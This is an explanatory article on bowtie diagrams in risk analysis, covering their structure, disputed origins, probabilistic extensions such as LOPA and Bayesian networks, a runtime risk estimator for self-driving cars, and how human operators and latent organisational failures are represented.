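# Bowtie models in risk analysis and their extension from human-machine systems to organisations and societies

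## The parts of a bowtie diagram and its origins, to the early 1990s

A bowtie diagram is a drawing of a single risk, shaped like a bow tie. The centre shows the moment when people lose control of something dangerous. Lines run from the causes on the left to the centre, and from there to the harmful outcomes on the right. On each line, the analyst marks the measures that should stop the sequence. The diagram spread through the chemical and oil industries, and companies in aviation, mining, shipping and healthcare now use it too, mostly to show staff and regulators how they prevent major accidents.

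Since the 1990s, authors have extended the bowtie method from equipment to human-machine systems, each made up of one or more people and the machines they use to carry out a task, analysed as a unit. Some have since extended it to organisations and whole societies. Others have applied it to artificial intelligence, where much of the interest lies in human oversight, the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce its risks. How much of the method carries over to these subjects depends on what it originally contained, and the original method is stricter than it looks.

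### A fuel tank that may overfill

*Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) includes a worked example of a bowtie for a petrol tank. A slightly altered version makes a good first example because it has every part of the diagram. The paper prepared the way for *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, and Britain's Energy Institute (EI). Until then, companies had drawn bowties to their own in-house rules, and Manton and colleagues rate the results from excellent to abysmal.

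The hazard is the petrol in the tank. A hazard is something present in normal operation that has the potential to cause harm. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, points out that hazards exist rather than happen, so a petrol fire is not a hazard. The analyst should also give the scale and location of the hazard, because a diagram based on "petrol" alone would be too general to help any depot.

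The top event goes at the centre of the diagram. It is the moment when control of the hazard is lost but no harm has yet followed, so there is still time to act. For this tank, it is petrol spilling over the rim.

A threat is a cause that could by itself bring about the top event if nothing stopped it. The left side of the diagram shows two threats. In the first, a pipeline delivery continues after the tank is full. In the second, an operator starts a transfer with the valves in the wrong positions, so petrol meant for a neighbouring tank flows into this one, which is already full. Wrongly set valves alone are not a threat, because no petrol moves until somebody starts the pump. Nor is a broken safety device. Manton and colleagues give the example of a car with failed brakes, which is not dangerous while parked in the garage, so the threat is driving at speed. The UK Civil Aviation Authority,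 which publishes guidance on bowties for airlines, says that listing a failed control as a threat is a very common mistake.

The preventive barriers sit between the threats and the top event. On the first path, a high-level alarm prompts an operator to close the inlet valve, and an automatic switch shuts the inlet if the level keeps rising. On the second path, an operator compares the levels in the two tanks, notices that the intended one is not filling, and stops the pump. The same automatic switch is the next barrier on this path.

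The right side shows two consequences, the harmful outcomes that could follow the top event. The vapour may ignite and cause an explosion that kills people nearby, or the petrol may soak into the ground and reach drinking water. Each path has a recovery barrier, which stops or reduces the harm. The barrier for the explosion is a gas alarm and evacuation, and the barrier for the pollution is a bund, a wall around the tank that holds a spill. CCPS calls recovery barriers "mitigation barriers" and accepts ones that only reduce the harm, whereas it requires a preventive barrier to be able to stop its threat completely.

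Careful bowties differ from decorative ones mainly in their rules for what counts as a barrier. Manton and colleagues require a barrier to be effective, independent of the other barriers on its path, and auditable. An active barrier must also have three elements, called detect, decide and act. With the high-level alarm, a sensor registers the level, and an operator hears the alarm, chooses a response and shuts the valve. The alarm is therefore a small human-machine system within one box of the diagram. The bund is a passive barrier, which works by being there. Training and written procedures do not count as barriers, because neither can stop rising petrol. They belong lower in the diagram, where they support a barrier by countering degradation factors, the conditions that weaken it.

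Under these rules, a path usually has two to five barriers. Older diagrams often had many more. In *Optimising hazard management by workforce engagement and supervision*, a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, Trbojevic (2008) complained that bowties in use tended to show many "barriers", most of which were notices and existing procedures that would do nothing once the threat had materialised. A manager who counted them would overestimate the plant's safety.

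A tank like this one overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005. Manton and colleagues recount that some months earlier, staff had taken the overfill switch out of service for maintenance and had not put it back correctly, so that in effect it responded to a low level instead of a dangerously high one. The vapour exploded early on a Sunday morning, when nobody was about, and nobody died. But the fire melted the sealant between the concrete sections of the bund, and petrol ran off the site and polluted a drinking-water aquifer. The bowtie puts explosion and pollution on separate lines, each with its own barrier. The standard drawing has no line to show one consequence destroying the barrier against another, as happened at Buncefield.

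### Where to put the centre

A team building a bowtie defines the hazard first, then the top event, the consequences, the threats and finally the barriers. A badly chosen top event therefore undermines every later step. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Top events* describes the right choice as usually an unsafe state "that is not yet an accident". For stored fuel, the top event is loss of containment, not the fire that may follow.

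If the team chose the fire as the top event, the alarm, the switch and the gas detectors would all be on the left, leaving little on the right except firefighting and rescue. The diagram would also omit pollution without a fire, because that is not a consequence of burning. Wolters Kluwer (2022), a vendor of bowtie software, lists choosing a top event that is already a disaster as a major pitfall. If the team chose something earlier, such as "level above the normal maximum", the alarm and the automatic switch would move to the right and become recovery barriers, even though nothing had escaped yet. The left would then contain mostly scheduling slips. For a chemical reactor, Primatech considers loss of temperature control too early, the blast wave from an explosion too late, and the bursting of the reactor under pressure arguably best.

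The breadth of the top event matters as well as its timing. Primatech notes that "tank overflow" may be too narrow, since a tank can also lose its contents through a corroded wall, and suggests "loss of hydrocarbon from tank". "Loss of process fluid" would be too broad, because liquid and vapour may call for different barriers. Definitions of the top event also differ slightly, with Trbojevic's including some degree of harm and the aviation authority's including none. This difference is small for a leak, but for slower kinds of harm it could determine which point in the sequence of events the diagram is centred on.

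### Two trees joined at the top event

The bowtie is related to two older kinds of diagram, which engineers developed in the decades after the Second World War for weapons, space and nuclear projects. One is the fault tree. The analyst writes an unwanted event at the top of the page, which is where the phrase "top event" comes from, and works downwards to the failures that could produce it, joining them with logical gates. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must occur together, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

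For the petrol tank, let D stand for a delivery that runs past the tank's capacity, A for a failure of the alarm or of the operator's response, M for a misdirected transfer, C for a failure to compare the levels, and S for a failure of the automatic switch. The tree then reads:

overflow = (D and A and S) or (M and C and S)

An event tree runs the other way, forward in time from the overflow. The analyst follows a series of yes-or-no questions, here whether the vapour ignites, whether people get away in time, and whether the bund holds. Three questions give up to eight outcomes. In one of them, the petrol stays in the bund, nobody is hurt, and the depot has to pay for the cleanup.

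A fault tree turned on its side and joined to an event tree at the overflow has the outline of a bowtie. CCPS nevertheless stresses the differences, because the bowtie leaves out much of the logic in the two trees. It doesn't show the gates, though they are still implied. Separate threats are linked by an implied OR, and each barrier implies an AND between a challenge to the barrier and the barrier's failure. On the right, the bowtie omits the branches on which a barrier succeeds. It also omits conditions that are not barriers, such as the wind direction, or whether the vapour ignites early as a flash fire or late as an explosion.

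Some of this costs little. Other parts of it matter. The formula above can be rearranged:

overflow = S and ((D and A) or (M and C))

This form shows that no path leads to an overflow while the switch works, and that a broken switch weakens both paths at once. The bowtie shows the switch as two boxes on separate lines, so a reader may count two barriers when the depot has only one. Bowties also represent joint causes poorly. A slightly oversized delivery and a tank slightly fuller than the records show can together cause a spill, but neither does so alone, so neither can be a threat in the diagram. A fault tree would join them with an AND gate, whereas in a bowtie the analyst has to notice the combination and enter it as one threat.

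In exchange, the engineer gets a page that people will read. Manton and colleagues write for operators and maintenance technicians who struggle through hundreds of pages of hazard studies. Some analysts keep the gates and attach probabilities to them, which produces a rather different tool with the same name. In *The bowtie method* (2016), De Ruijter and Guldenmund propose that people state whether they are using the qualitative or the quantitative kind.

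### Who drew it first

Two stories place the invention in or around 1979, and both involve Australia. The better known one credits Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then Britain's largest chemical company. In the usual version, the bowtie was first mentioned in the notes for an ICI course on hazard analysis given at the University of Queensland in 1979. CCPS repeats this but cautions that the exact origin is not completely clear. Pilkington repeats it too in *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*, and adds a belief that the diagrams were first called "butterfly diagrams" and grew out of the cause-consequence diagrams of the 1970s. *Bow-tie analysis of a fatal underground coal mine collision* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and Steiner, 2014) quotes the claim from the website of a software product, Bow-tie Pro. The later versions share much of the website's wording, so they are hardly independent evidence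 for it.

Firmer evidence comes from Mark Latham's history *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). Latham, a chemical engineer who joined ICI's Australian company in the 1970s, wrote to former colleagues in 2017. One of them, James Hawksley, remembered attending a two-week ICI course in 1975 at which David Gill, of the company's Mond Division, presented his work on the bowtie. Another, Derek Griffiths, reported that Gill's internal paper was part of the 1979 course notes, and that staff at the University of Queensland did not receive those notes until 2007. If Griffiths is right, the notes were ICI's own, and the familiar story is wrong about where they came from.

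The rival story credits Derek Viner, who taught safety at the Ballarat College of Advanced Education in Victoria. An earlier version of the Wikipedia article *Bow-tie diagram* contains a first-person account by "the originator" of the model, evidently Viner. In 1979 or 1980, during the first run of a graduate diploma, he was trying to explain that one event can have several causes and several results. His first attempt, with lozenge shapes, met blank stares, so he drew a small circle in the middle of the blackboard to represent the start of a fall. He put slips, trips and knocks on the left and the four ways a fall can end on the right, from regaining balance to dropping to another level. A student called out that it looked like a bow tie. Some of the class came from ICI in Melbourne, and the writer presumes that they took the drawing back to the company without acknowledgement.

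That last step is weak. If Hawksley's memory of 1975 is sound, ICI had the bowtie four years before the class met. It is at least as plausible that the diagram passed from ICI to the class. Latham records that Mark Tweeddale, the project safety manager of ICI Australia, took the two-week course in Britain in 1978 and used it to prepare a shorter one, which 30 colleagues attended in Melbourne and Sydney in 1979. If the shorter course included Gill's diagram, a student from ICI could have recognised the shape on Viner's blackboard. But Hawksley was recalling an event from 42 years earlier, and may have attached a later name to an earlier sketch. The claim for ICI has the earlier date and a document, the 1979 notes, while Viner's account is more detailed but rests on a single witness. Independent invention would not be surprising, since fault trees and event trees were both in use and meet at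 the same event.

Pitblado and Weijand, cited by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, give a third date, saying that the barrier diagram was developed in the early 1990s in Australia and the Netherlands simultaneously. Robin Pitblado later became a principal author of the CCPS handbook, which gives the ICI account instead. Both accounts can be true if the diagram's shape dates from the 1970s and its systematic rows of barriers from the 1990s, although Viner says he pointed out to his class that control measures could go on every path.

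### Loss of control over energy

Whoever drew the diagram first, Viner contributed a theory of what belongs in its middle, which the ICI story lacks. He worked from the idea that damage to people and things always involves energy, whether from motion, height, heat, pressure, electricity or chemical reaction. The psychologist James Gibson and the physician William Haddon had made similar arguments in the 1960s and early 1970s. According to a notice on the ticket site TryBooking for one of Viner's classes, damage occurs only when the energy that reaches a person or structure exceeds what that person or structure can resist.

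Viner defines the central event as the moment when people lose control of the damaging properties of an energy source. In Viner's classroom example, the energy is that of a body at a height, and the event is the start of its fall. For a pressure vessel, the event is the breach of the wall. Viner meant this definition to repair a circular one from 1977, in which the risk analyst William Rowe described an event as what produces outcomes and an outcome as what follows an event. The definition also has a practical use, because there are only so many forms of energy and an analyst can check a site for each one, hoping to list every event. Viner argues that without such a rule, risks multiply until nobody can manage them.

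He did allow for losses that involve no energy, such as a strike, a failed supplier or a withdrawn licence, and widened the definition to cover loss of control over anything that can damage an organisation or make it lose something it values. The wider definition is reasonable, but it no longer provides a finite list, which was the basis of the best argument for completeness.

Even where energy is plainly involved, the rule can leave some choice of top event when people's actions also matter. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues analysed a death at the Moranbah North coal mine in Queensland in 2007. A shuttle car, a vehicle that carries coal away from the cutting machine, pinned that machine's operator against the tunnel wall. The car's inexperienced driver panicked, and the steering wheel worked in reverse in that direction of travel. He moved the car again and crushed the operator. The paper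 defines the top event as loss of control over a source of energy, but its diagram is centred on the driver's lack of awareness that moving the car would endanger the operator. A stricter reading of the energy rule would put the centre at the moment the car swung towards the operator. A sensor that halts the car when someone is close would then be a preventive barrier, whereas in the paper's diagram it would be a recovery barrier.

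### Shell and Piper Alpha

Royal Dutch Shell was the first large company to make bowties part of its ordinary business, in the early 1990s. The usual explanation is that it was responding to the disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 and severely criticised the industry's poor understanding of its hazards. Wolters Kluwer's *The historie of bowtie* describes the disaster, the Cullen report and Shell's adoption of bowties in that order, and Manton and colleagues write that Shell took the criticism to heart. One of them worked at Shell, which gives the claim some weight, but they cite no document for it.

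The order of events fits this account, but Shell was already interested in the causes of accidents before the fire. Its managers had decided that too many people were dying in the company's operations, and Shell was paying for research at the universities of Leiden and Manchester, where the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and James Reason looked for the organisational conditions behind human error. Pilkington credits that collaboration with developing the bowtie further and with Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which defences are slices with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up.

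Griffiths told Latham that he and Gill taught ICI's hazard analysis course to Shell in the Netherlands in 1991, and that the Shell participants had not seen Gill's bowtie before. Latham cautiously suggests that Shell's interest in the diagram may have begun with that course. This too is one man's recollection, but it includes the people, the year and the route, which the Piper Alpha account does not. Most likely, the disaster made the whole industry want a clearer way to show its hazards, Shell's own research had prepared it to think in terms of defences, and Shell got the diagram from ICI.

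According to Trbojevic, the first bowtie program was THESIS, which Shell's exploration and production arm developed in the 1990s. Shell designed it so that managers and workers could assemble the information for a health, safety and environmental management system. Because Shell required the program, it became widely used for the safety cases of offshore drilling facilities. A safety case is the document in which an operator sets out how it controls its major hazards.

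## How bowties came to be used for calculation

A safety case has to show that an operator has reduced its risks far enough, which a drawing of barriers cannot do without numbers. Engineers already attached probabilities to fault trees and event trees, so they could do the same with a bowtie without having to change the drawing. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) describes the bowtie as a qualitative model that analysts can also use for calculation once they have annotated it.

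The annotations are of two sorts. Each threat gets a frequency, the number of times a year the analyst expects it to occur. Each barrier gets a probability of failing when something calls on it. Then:

frequency of the top event = the sum, over all threats, of (frequency of the threat × failure probability of every preventive barrier on its path)

frequency of a consequence = frequency of the top event × failure probability of every recovery barrier on its path

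Iddir (2015), in *Bow tie*, sets out the work in the same order, with the top event first and the recovery barriers afterwards.

Take the petrol tank again, with invented numbers and slightly simpler barriers. Deliveries run past the tank's capacity 0.1 times a year, and misdirected transfers occur 0.5 times a year. Both threats now meet the same two barriers. One is an alarm with an operator's response, which fails one time in ten, and the other is an automatic shut-off, which fails one time in a hundred. The sum is:

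(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.0006 overflows a year

That is one overflow in about 1,700 years. Suppose two recovery barriers stand between an overflow and a fire, such as a system that cuts power to anything that could spark and a layer of foam over the spill. If each barrier fails one time in ten, fires occur 0.000006 times a year, or once in about 170,000 years.

The figure of 170,000 years comes entirely from multiplication, not observation, and multiplying is correct only if the barriers fail independently, so that the failure of one makes the failure of the next no more likely. The shut-off can appear on both paths without causing an error, because each delivery or transfer uses it only once. The calculation can be wrong if two barriers on the same path are linked.

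### One cause, two failed barriers

Suppose that the depot's managers may have cancelled the maintenance programme, and that there is a probability of 0.005 that this has left both the alarm and the shut-off dead when a threat arrives. Engineers call the failure of several barriers for one shared reason a common-cause failure. The probability that both barriers fail is now:

0.005 + (0.995 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.005995

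Without the shared cause it was 0.001. Overflows and fires both become about six times as frequent, with overflows rising to 0.0036 a year. The next table, also with invented numbers, compares two ways of lowering the figure.

| Case | Probability that both barriers fail | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent barriers | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |
| Shared cause added | 0.0060 | 0.0036 |
| Shared cause, with a shut-off ten times as reliable | 0.0051 | 0.0031 |
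| Shared cause half as likely, original shut-off | 0.0035 | 0.0021 |

The better shut-off cuts overflows by only about 15 per cent here, whereas it would have cut them tenfold if the barriers were independent. Even if the alarm and shut-off were otherwise perfect, their dependence on the same maintenance would leave 0.003 overflows a year. One management decision can therefore matter more than any single barrier, although it does not appear on the path from threat to top event.

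Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal the problem. Over many tests, the alarm would fail about 10.5 per cent of the time and the shut-off about 1.5 per cent, both close to what the depot expected. An analyst who multiplied these rates would get 0.0016, roughly a quarter of the true figure. To find the link, the analyst would have to check whether the failures coincide or ask who maintains both devices.

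A deliberate attack is a shared cause of barrier failure that is difficult to model, because an intruder can choose which barriers to disable. Some analysts attach attack trees, which break an attack into steps, to the left side of the bowtie. They then give each combination of failures one likelihood for accidents and another for attacks, as *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) describes.

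### Fifteen calculations for real tanks

After the Buncefield explosion, British regulators and the fuel industry settled on layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to calculate the risk of overfilling a tank. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), places the layers of protection on the left and right sides of a bowtie. The LOPA formula is the one above with two more sets of multipliers, which account for some of the conditions that the drawing leaves out. "Enabling conditions" are circumstances that must hold for a failure to matter, such as the tank being filled at the time. "Conditional modifiers" include the probabilities of calm weather, of ignition and of somebody being within range.

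Under the guidance, analysts using the simplest form of LOPA must count two barriers as one if they share a sensor, a valve or an operator. They may claim partial independence only after a more detailed study, typically with fault trees and an assessment of human reliability. They may assign a failure probability no lower than 0.1 to an alarm that runs through the plant's ordinary control system, and may assign 0.01 to an automatic shut-off only if it meets the safety standard for such systems.

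These limits can change how a regulator classifies a risk. For an accident that would kill one person, the Health and Safety Executive treats a frequency of 0.000006 a year as "broadly acceptable". At 0.000036 a year, the operator has to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If each fire in the invented example killed one person, the cancelled maintenance would move the tank from the first category to the second.

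Companies did not always follow the rules on independence. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, collected 15 calculations that operators of fuel depots had submitted to the regulator, and examined seven of them in detail. The final frequencies ranged from about one accident in 50 million years to one in 450 years. Some of that spread may be real, because the sites and fuels differed. But in the case with the highest frequency, the accident appears fifteen times more frequent with the protection than without it, so there is a mistake somewhere.

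Many of the 15 failed to show that their barriers were independent, and often the same level gauge or control computer seemed to serve more than one. One company counted a failed gauge as a cause of overfilling, then took credit for an alarm that depended on the same gauge. It also multiplied its result by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together these made the accident look ten times rarer, and the reviewers suggested removing both. Most of the companies used 0.1 as the probability that an operator would fail to respond to an alarm, a value they had copied from a standard without evidence from their own sites.

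Eleven of the 15 calculations nevertheless led to recommendations for a new or better overfill protection system, usually one that closes the inlet valve automatically. Chambers and colleagues thought this was a good position to take, given the problems they had found. This suggests that such calculations can help a company decide whether it needs another barrier, even when the final frequency is not credible.

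### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for each combination of states of the variables pointing to it. For the tank, the analyst would add a variable for the cancelled maintenance and draw arrows from it to the alarm and the shut-off.

The network can also use new evidence. With the same invented numbers, if an inspector tests the shut-off and finds that it has failed, the probability that the shared cause is present rises from 0.005 to 0.33, and the probability that the alarm would also fail rises from about 0.10 to 0.40. If the tank actually overflows, the probability of the shared cause rises to 0.83, so the investigators would have reason to start with the maintenance records. In an ordinary bowtie, the alarm's failure probability would stay at 0.1 until somebody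 changed it by hand.

*Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network* (Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte, 2013) gives a procedure for converting a bowtie into a Bayesian network. Each basic cause in the fault tree and each barrier becomes a variable, and the logical gates become probability tables. A final variable lists the possible consequences, with an extra state, "safe", for when the top event does not happen. The analyst then adds an arrow wherever one failure changes the probability of another. Without these added arrows, the network gave the same results as the bowtie, so any difference in results comes from the arrows.

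*Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches* (Khakzad Rostami, 2012), the doctoral thesis behind that paper, applies the procedure to drilling a deep-water oil well. The top event is a "kick", an inflow of oil or gas into the well, and the consequence to avoid is a blowout, in which the oil or gas escapes. The recovery barriers are the crew's detection of the kick, a stack of four devices called a blowout preventer, and the steel casing that lines the well. The plain bowtie gives a blowout probability of 2.55 in a million.

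That figure is too low because it leaves out two shared causes. The weight of the drilling mud holds back the oil and gas, and the crew may use one density meter both to mix the mud and to check the returning mud for signs of a kick. A faulty meter can then help to cause a kick and also hide it. Poor cementing around the casing can start a kick by letting mud leak away, and can also weaken the casing that should contain the kick. With both causes in the network, the probability of a blowout rises to 4.60 in a million, or 1.8 times the original estimate.

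The thesis then uses the network to infer causes from an outcome. If a blowout has occurred, the probability that the casing failed rises from 0.0002 to 0.975, and the probability of mud losses around it rises from 0.01 to about 0.55. The thesis also updates the probabilities using near misses, such as pump and power failures. After five weeks of these, the probability of a kick is more than four times its starting value, and that of a blowout is more than seven times. Khakzad Rostami made up the near misses to demonstrate the method and assumed the strength of the cementing effect, so the results do not describe a real well.

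The network includes only the links that someone thought to draw. In the model, each of the four devices in the blowout preventer fails once in 10,000 demands, and neither shared cause affects them. Multiplying the four probabilities gives one failure of the whole stack in ten thousand trillion demands. But the devices sit on the same wellhead and the same crew maintains them, so they could fail together. Only two years before the thesis, a blowout preventer had failed to seal a well in the Deepwater Horizon disaster. An arrow from a shared cause to all four devices would probably have mattered more than the density meter.

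Updating is risky because a few events can greatly change a small probability. The thesis also models a fire at a factory in Bellwood, Illinois, where vapour from a heated mixing tank ignited in June 2006 and killed one person. Four years of hypothetical incident records raise the estimated probability of the worst kind of fire by four orders of magnitude, although none of those records includes such a fire. That increase may be appropriate if the original estimates were little more than guesses. But this sensitivity also means that a plant with poor incident records would get a poor forecast even from a good network.

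### A bowtie recalculated while the car drives

A factory can revise its risk estimates once a year, but a self-driving car's risk can change within a minute, such as when it drives from sunshine into heavy rain. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) turned the bowtie into a program that repeatedly estimates risk while a vehicle is moving. The work came from Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, with funding from the American military research agency DARPA.

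A program needs a more exact definition of a bowtie than a drawing does. ReSonAte defines a bowtie as a set of eight items, (N, C, f_t, h, f_d, f_b, f_e, f_s). N is the set of boxes, C is the set of arrows between them, and h is the hazard. The function f_t labels each box as an event or a barrier, f_d describes it in words, and f_s gives each event a class of severity. The function f_e gives the frequency of an event, and f_b gives the probability that a barrier works. Both depend on the current state, which consists of the faults present in the vehicle, the conditions around it and the readings of its monitors. The diagram must have exactly one top event, at least one threat and at least one consequence, and paths may join or split only at the top event.

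For a known state s, the calculation is the familiar one:

frequency of the later event in s = frequency of the earlier event in s × failure probability in s of every barrier between them

Hartsell and colleagues state that the calculation assumes no two barriers share a way of failing. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the failure probabilities depend on the state s, and the calculation therefore misses only the shared causes that nobody measures. If rain weakens two barriers and s records that it is raining, the program raises both failure probabilities before multiplying them. It could account for the cancelled maintenance at the petrol depot in the same way, provided that s included it.

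The formula for an uncertain state is flawed. It averages the frequency of the top event over all possible states, separately averages the failure probability of the recovery barriers, and multiplies the two averages. When a condition weakens both sides of the bowtie at once, the formula misses the combined effect and its result is too low. The car experiment avoided this by treating the state as known.

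The experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator. The threats were pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in the car's path, and the top event was the car approaching an obstruction at an unsafe speed. This top event is well chosen because the car may still stop in time. The preventive barrier on each path was the neural network that normally steered the car from camera images. The recovery barrier was a radar-based automatic emergency brake, and the only consequence was a collision.

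To find out how often the neural network failed, the researchers ran 300 simulated scenes in which a vehicle in the car's path was the only threat. They counted the scenes that led to the top event under each condition, such as a blurred or partly covered camera. If k of n scenes led to the top event, they estimated the barrier's probability of success as 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate below 1 when a small sample happens to contain no failures. Ten scenes without a failure, for example, give 11/12. The team used the same figures for pedestrians, because the neural network seemed to recognise them about as well as vehicles.

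They then compared the estimates with what happened in 608 test runs, with varied weather and deliberate camera faults. The car crashed 0.829 times a minute on average, which means a 56 per cent chance of at least one crash in any minute. Higher estimates went with more collisions, but estimates above one a minute were too high. The changing estimate also fitted the results better than a fixed rate of 0.829, even though the researchers had calculated that rate from the same runs. The log-likelihood rose from −740.7 to −709.8, a modest improvement equivalent to giving the actual number of crashes in each run a probability about 5 per cent higher on average.

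The risk calculation itself took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its data lengthened each cycle of the car's software from 24 to 217 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels nearly three metres in the extra time.

A second, preliminary test used a simulated underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline past obstacles. The estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25 when one thruster lost power, then fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its other thrusters. Unlike a printed diagram, the bowtie could be used to update the estimate after both the fault and the vehicle's response.

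The method depended on frequent crashes, which occurred because both vehicles were prototypes. Hartsell and colleagues point out that a finished product would fail only in rare combinations of bad conditions, which random simulation would seldom produce. They proposed steering later simulations towards such cases. They also planned to add margins of error to the estimates, forecast future risk, and let a vehicle switch to another controller when its risk rose too high.

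Since then, researchers have proposed probabilistic risk assessment for many other kinds of AI system, while process engineers have continued to combine bowties with Bayesian networks. Much of the newer process work deals with the shortage of data. In *Process accident prediction using Bayesian network based on IT2Fs and Z-number*, Mirzaei Aliabadi, Abbassi and colleagues (2024) asked experts on spherical storage tanks how likely each basic failure was and how confident they were in their answers, and used both in the calculation. Including the uncertainty is sensible, but not every study's results reflect it. *Quantitative risk estimation of CNG station by using fuzzy bayesian networks*, which covers a natural gas filling station, gives the frequency of a leak as 0.054831905 a year, which is more precise than any filling station's operating history could justify.

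## How people and organisations were brought into the diagram, 1990s to 2018

Most of the fuel-depot calculations that British reviewers examined in 2009 represented the control-room operator by a single number, a one-in-ten chance of failing to respond to an alarm. A manager can do little with that number, because it is the same whether the operator never heard the alarm or had heard forty that hour and stopped listening. It also leaves out whoever decided how many alarms the control room should have. Psychologists and engineers had worked on such problems since the 1980s, mostly without bowties in mind. By 2018, chemical industry guidance had incorporated some of their findings into the diagram.

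### A person as a barrier

Manton and colleagues classify active barriers by whether a person or a machine does the detecting, the deciding and the acting. The petrol tank could have all three of their kinds:

| Barrier | Detects | Decides | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shut-off | Level switch | Logic controller | Powered valve |
| Alarm and response | Level sensor and alarm | Operator | Operator, by closing a valve |
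| Inspection round | Operator | Operator | Operator, by pressing a stop button |

Other things being equal, they rank passive barriers, such as the bund, as the strongest and barriers that consist entirely of human actions as the weakest.

The detect-decide-act test identifies incomplete barriers. A shut-off valve that receives no signal to close is not a barrier, and neither is an alarm that nobody has to answer. The test also stops analysts from counting one barrier several times. AIChE's *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method* gives the example of a gas leak, where the detector, the operator's assessment and the emergency shutdown together make one barrier. CCPS reproduces a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 supposed barriers on the left and 32 on the right.

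The tank alarm has all three elements, but a barrier must also be effective, independent and auditable. If the petrol takes ten minutes to rise from the alarm level to the rim and the operator needs fifteen to reach a hand-operated valve, the barrier cannot stop the overflow. If the alarm takes its reading from the same gauge that misled the operator about how much room the tank had, it is not independent of the threat. Nobody can audit the response unless the depot runs timed drills or keeps records of real alarms.

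Companies normally write performance specifications for safety equipment, but McLeod and Randle (2017) complain that they rarely, if ever, write them for the people on whom a barrier depends. Their paper, *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management*, came from Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors and includes a sample standard for a crane driver's response to an overload alarm. The driver must understand the alarm within one second, be able to stop the crane within three, and not begin a lift if the alarm is out of order. Stopping should take no judgement, though working out how to lower the load safely will. A standard for the tank might set the number of minutes available, name the valve to close, and require someone to cover the control room during breaks. INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, similarly examines a human barrier's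 independence, efficiency and response time before giving it a confidence level.

Duijm (2017), in *SafetyBarrierManager, a software tool to perform risk analysis using ARAMIS's principles*, gives timing as a further reason why training is not a barrier. A barrier responds when a dangerous situation arises, whereas people carry out training and maintenance on a schedule, whether or not a tank is about to overflow. When an operator follows a written procedure, the operator's response is the barrier, and the procedure makes that response more reliable.

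The distinction is not always clear. Duijm's software accepts as barriers some precautions that people plan in advance, such as venting a tank before anyone enters it, because these precautions are closely tied to daily work. The CIEHF's diagram of a crane lift shows "Planning and Lifting Procedure" as a barrier, with the driver's competence among the five measures that support it. A procedure would not qualify as a barrier under the CCPS rules, although the two groups shared members and reached similar conclusions on most other points.

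Similar reasoning rules out "operator error" as a threat. Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book*, include a deliberately poor bowtie for the tank that uses this label. The term is too vague to guide the choice of barriers, because it covers everything from a slip of the hand to a deliberate violation. In the corrected version, the threat is that more petrol flows into the tank than it has room for. Manton and colleagues accept a very specific error as a threat, such as opening a valve too soon, but prefer to avoid it.

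The correction removes people almost entirely from the main lines of the diagram. Most of the entries about them move to the smaller lines underneath, which show what weakens each barrier and what keeps it working. In the tank example, most of these entries are things that people do to keep the alarm effective. Manton and colleagues conclude that operators do far more to prevent an overflow than to cause one. This may well be true, but counting boxes in a diagram cannot establish it.

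### Latent failures and Tripod Beta

An operator who ignores an alarm usually has reasons, and some of them date from before the operator was hired. The psychologist James Reason, whose research Shell helped fund, distinguished between active and latent failures. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the process, and its effects appear almost at once. A latent failure is a weakness that a designer or manager left in the system, sometimes years earlier. It does no visible harm until an active failure or an unusual event exposes it. Reason compared latent failures to pathogens that a body carries before it falls ill.

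Shell turned this research into a method for investigating accidents, Tripod Beta. The team that developed it also worked on Shell's bowtie software, and both tools became graphical after Microsoft released Windows 3.1 in 1992. A Tripod diagram shows how an accident happened, whereas a bowtie shows what could happen. The investigator first divides the accident into groups of three: an agent of change, an object, and the event that results when the agent acts on the object. When a petrol tank overflows, for example, the agent is the flow of petrol, the object is the full tank and the event is the spill. The spilled petrol can then be the agent in another group, in which it pollutes the soil.

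The investigator next marks the barriers that should have prevented each event, and works backwards from each one that failed. At Buncefield, the overfill switch did not work because somebody had returned it to service in the wrong position. In Tripod, this act is the immediate cause. The investigator then looks for the precondition, the circumstance that made the act likely. The technician may not have understood how the switch worked. Finally, the investigator looks for the underlying cause, a weakness in management, leadership or culture. Perhaps nobody was responsible for passing on the manufacturer's instructions.

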